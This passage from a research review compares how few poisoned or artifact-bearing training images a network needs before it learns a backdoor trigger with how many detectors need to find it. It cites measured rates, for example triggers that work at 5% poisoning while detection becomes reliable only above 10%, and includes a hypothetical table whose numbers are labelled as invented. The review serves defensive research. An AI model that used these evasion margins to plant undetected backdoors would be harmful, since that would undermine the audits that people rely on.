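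The method can work without the hint when the network makes mistakes on ordinary images. In Bacha and George's experiment with sheep and cows, the most influential training images for a misclassified sheep were sheep with the square, and the maps marked the square. However, the CIFAR-10 networks made few such mistakes until almost every training dog had the square, although they misclassified patched ships when far fewer dogs had it. The gap between learning and detection could therefore be wide for a user with only ordinary test images. This is an inference from the accuracy curves, because Bacha and George did not run the sweep from ordinary images.

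### Backdoor detectors at several rates

Backdoor studies more often report both learning and detection, because they test how reliably the trigger works and how reliably a detector catches it. The detectors also do not need to be given the trigger in advance.

*PiDAn* (2022) tests a detector of that name on ImageNet and a dataset of German traffic signs. The detector calculates an anomaly index and raises an alarm when the index exceeds a fixed threshold. At poisoning rates above 10%, the index exceeded the threshold in every setting. At 5%, the poisoned images may escape detection, and the trigger still worked 65% of the time on ImageNet and 80% on the traffic signs.

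If a 50% success rate counts as learning, the learning threshold is a poisoning rate below 5% on both datasets, and detection becomes reliable at a poisoning rate of about 10% or less. The gap between the two thresholds could be small or large, because there are no measurements at lower poisoning rates. If learning requires a 95% success rate, which the paper describes as usual for backdoors, the networks had not learned the trigger at a 5% poisoning rate either, and the two thresholds could be the same.

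*Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) varies the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 from 1% to 10%. Its detector searches each image for the smallest pattern that preserves the network's output, which in a poisoned image is often just the trigger. At 1%, which is 500 images if the rate is a share of the whole training set, most of the backdoors worked at least 90% of the time. The detector performed well at every rate tested, though slightly worse on four of the backdoors at rates above 5%. The thresholds for learning and detection may therefore both be below 1%, and these results show no gap between them for this detector.

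Three older detectors in the same comparison, including the spectral-signature method of Tran and colleagues, were much more sensitive to the rate. Sensitivity does not always mean failing at low rates, since a method that looks for outliers can also fail when poisoned images make up about half of the target class.

The table summarises the measurements on images.

| Study | Rate | Reliance | Detection | Artifact known to the user? |
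|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacha and George | 0% to 100% of dogs | Rises quickly | Localisation rises too | Yes |
| *PiDAn* | 5% | Trigger works 65% or 80% of the time | May fail | No |
| *PiDAn* | Above 10% | Higher than at 5% | Index passes the alarm value in every setting | No |
| *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* | 1% | At least 90% for most triggers | Good for its own detector | No |
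| Anders and colleagues | 20% of one digit | Varies between digits | Clear clusters for six of ten digits | Known in the experiment, but not used for clustering |

False alarms are harder to compare. The detection score in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* is the area under the ROC curve, which accounts for clean images wrongly ranked as poisoned. Bacha and George include a network trained without squares in their sweep, but neither they nor Anders and colleagues report a false-alarm rate.

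Published detection rates depend strongly on the poisoning rate the experimenter chooses. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses a low poisoning rate in its main experiments to make detection as difficult as possible, and all the detectors do badly. At a 10% poisoning rate, the existing detector MMBD identified 66% to 98% of cases, depending on the backdoor, and an improved version identified 88% to 100%. The original papers for the competing detectors also used much higher poisoning rates. A drop in detection at low poisoning rates does not by itself establish a gap between learning and detection, since the backdoor may weaken as well.

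### An argument that effective poisoning is detectable

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) challenges the idea that networks learn planted examples before tools can find them. It proves an upper limit on how often its test misses poisoned data when the attack is effective. In experiments, the test stayed below that limit and raised few false alarms. The paper also suggests that attacks fail when the poisoning rate is too low or too high.

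The theorem concerns deliberate poisoning that meets its definition of "effective", so it does not guarantee that this test would detect all planted data a network relies on. An artifact on correctly labelled images may have too weak an effect to meet that definition. The test could then miss an artifact that the network relies on a little, without contradicting the theorem.

The paper acknowledges that its measure of success also overstates how effective attacks are. It counts every triggered image that receives the target label, including images that already belong to the target class and those a clean network would also have misclassified. In a task with ten equal classes, a trigger with no effect would score about 10%.

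Detection and protection can also have different thresholds. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) counts a detector as successful if it finds more than 80% of the poisoned images, and a defence as successful if the trigger still works less than 20% of the time after it is applied. A detector that finds 85% of 500 poisoned images meets the first standard but leaves 75 in the dataset. Yang and colleagues' networks began to give wrong answers with around 10 to 100 planted images, so 75 could be enough for a network to learn the artifact again.

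### When detection comes first

Tools can also report artifacts that a network barely uses. On Anders and colleagues' coloured digits, clustering made this error for the digit 1, and for the digit 8 it missed an artifact that the network used. Apart from the digit 1, every network with an accuracy above 50% on coloured digits had a separability score close to zero. Learning and detection therefore mostly agreed at this one rate.

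The watermark on zebras in Hinns and Martens's experiment is a similar case, because it ranked near the top at a rate where it hardly affected accuracy. Maps like those of Clark and colleagues highlight a watermark regardless of what the network has learned, so their detection threshold is zero and the ratio is below 1 only in a formal sense.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) tests whether attribution maps match a network's reliance on an artifact more closely when the experimenter controls how much the network needs it. The new labels depended on a planted change, such as a watermark, and matched the original labels in 50% to 100% of cases. With two classes and 50% agreement, the original features carry no information about the new labels, so an accurate network has to use the watermark. At 100% agreement, it can use either the watermark or the original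 features.

The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing credit between contributors, would then give the watermark all the credit at 50% and half of it at 100%. SHAP, an attribution method based on this rule, assigned clearly less importance to the watermark as the agreement rose. Gradient maps followed the expected range only for the class with the watermark. Because the experimenters knew where the watermark was, the test shows whether a map tracks the network's reliance on the watermark, but not whether anyone would discover it.

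Text studies show especially clearly that an artifact found in data may not be found in a model. Ravuru and Srivastava found no pattern in sentiment data that their models exploited, and correcting the models for the patterns that had passed the statistical tests did not help. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) examines synthetic data for training language models by reinforcement learning. A classifier detected a real statistical trace of authenticity in some subject areas, but the trace made no measurable difference to how much the models relied on shortcuts. The paper recommends first searching the data with a method that takes little computing power, then running a test that intervenes on the artifact if enough computing power is available.

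Conversely, a tool that searches only a sample of the data could miss a pattern that it would find in the full dataset, because the sample contains too few examples of it. Ravuru and Srivastava used 5,000 examples for discovery, while MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs. A pattern that occurs in 0.1% of the data would appear in only about five of the sampled examples, but in almost 400 of the examples used to train a model on the full dataset.

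None of these studies directly shows that a network learns an artifact at a rate well below the rate at which a tool finds it without help. *PiDAn* comes closest, since triggers often worked at 5% while detection was reliable only above 10%. That result applies to one detector and to images with planted triggers, and it does not establish the ratio between the two rates. For correctly labelled images, Bacha and George varied the rate but gave the method a hint, while Anders and colleagues clustered without a hint but used only one rate.

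### A hypothetical twentyfold gap

The following example uses invented numbers to show how to calculate the gap. Suppose researchers add a square to some of the 5,000 images in a target class, testing seven rates and training many networks at each rate. Reliance is the share of images from other classes that a network switches to the target class when the researchers add the square. A discovery method gives a reviewer a list of candidates, and detection is the share of networks for which the reviewer finds the square in the list.

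| Share of class | Images with the square | Reliance | Detection, 5 candidates | Detection, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 30% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 50% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 68% | 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 50 | 80% | 12% | 50% |
| 2% | 100 | 90% | 28% | 70% |
| 4% | 200 | 95% | 50% | 85% |
| 8% | 400 | 97% | 75% | 93% |

With a cut-off of 50% for both and a list of five candidates, the learning threshold is 0.2% and the detection threshold 4%, so the gap is 20. Other choices give very different gaps from the same networks:

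| Cut-off for reliance | Gap with 5 candidates | Gap with 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.5 |

Raising the cut-off for reliance to 90% moves the learning threshold to 2%, and showing the reviewer 50 candidates moves the detection threshold to 1%. With both changes, the artifact can be detected at a lower frequency than the network needs to learn it.

The longer list produces more false reports. If the reviewer mistakes 1% of ordinary candidates for artifacts, five candidates lead to a false report in about 5% of clean networks, but 50 candidates lead to one in about 39%. To keep false reports at 5% with the longer list, the reviewer could misjudge only about 0.1% of the candidates. A stricter reviewer would probably also miss more real squares, so a fair comparison would set the rate of false reports before measuring the detection threshold.

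### Clean networks and repeated runs

Clean networks also affect the learning threshold. Suppose the square makes 20% of the images switch to the target class even in networks that never saw it in training. A measured reliance of 50% then includes switches that learning didn't cause. If learning must account for half of the remaining 80%, measured reliance must reach 60%, which in the example happens when the square appears in about 0.33% of the class. The gap between learning and detection then shrinks from a factor of 20 to about 12.

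*Stable but Wrong* (2026) uses several of the necessary controls in an experiment on CIFAR-10. It adds a faint four-by-four-pixel marker to automobile images without changing their labels and repeats the experiment from five random starting points. Each network trained on the marked images has a clean counterpart, saved before the marker appeared in training.

The researchers also fixed in advance the rule for choosing the marker's strength, so they could not pick a strength after seeing which one gave the most striking result. In preliminary runs, the marker had to raise the network's sensitivity to it by at least 0.30 on average, while accuracy on automobiles stayed at 40% or more. For measuring a gap, a network trained just as long without the marker would be a better comparison than the earlier checkpoint, which has also had less training. Networks that saw the marker equally often in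 every class would be a useful second control.

Five runs per rate are too few to locate a detection threshold precisely. A tool that finds the artifact in half of all networks will find it in at most one of five about 19% of the time. With 20 networks, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 50% from 90% but not from 60%. The images that carry the artifact should also vary between runs.

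Researchers should also report the results for each network, because averages don't show how often the tool misses the square in networks that rely on it, and these cases matter most in an audit. Suppose that at one rate 16 of 20 networks rely on the square, and the tool reports it in ten. The tool could have missed the square in six to ten of those 16 networks, depending on how many of its reports were for networks that don't use the square. To find the actual number, researchers need to count the networks with each combination of reliance and detection.

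### Spacing the rates

The tested rates need to be close together at the low end. If a study tests only 0.1%, 1% and 10%, it may find that reliance passes its cut-off between the first two rates and detection between the last two. The detection threshold could then be anywhere from just above 1 to almost 100 times the reliance threshold. If each rate is roughly double the previous one, and the reliance threshold lies between 0.1% and 0.2% and the detection threshold between 2% and 4%, the ratio is between 10 and 40.

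A sweep over evenly spaced percentages wastes most of its runs on frequent artifacts. Among the examples Bacha and George printed from their sweep, the lowest non-zero proportion is 5%, or 250 of the 5,000 dog images in the CIFAR-10 training set. A sweep that starts with one image and doubles the number each time reaches 4,096 images in 13 runs and covers the range where Yang and colleagues saw the first effects.

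Sometimes a threshold lies outside the tested range. If networks learn an artifact at 0.2% and a tool still misses it at 8%, the highest rate tested, the gap is at least a factor of 40. If the networks already rely on the artifact at the lowest rate tested, the true learning threshold may be lower, so the calculated gap is again a minimum. The reviewers in Adebayo and colleagues' study did not clearly reject the network even when every image of the class carried the artifact. Reviewers like these may have no detection threshold, in which case the gap cannot be calculated.
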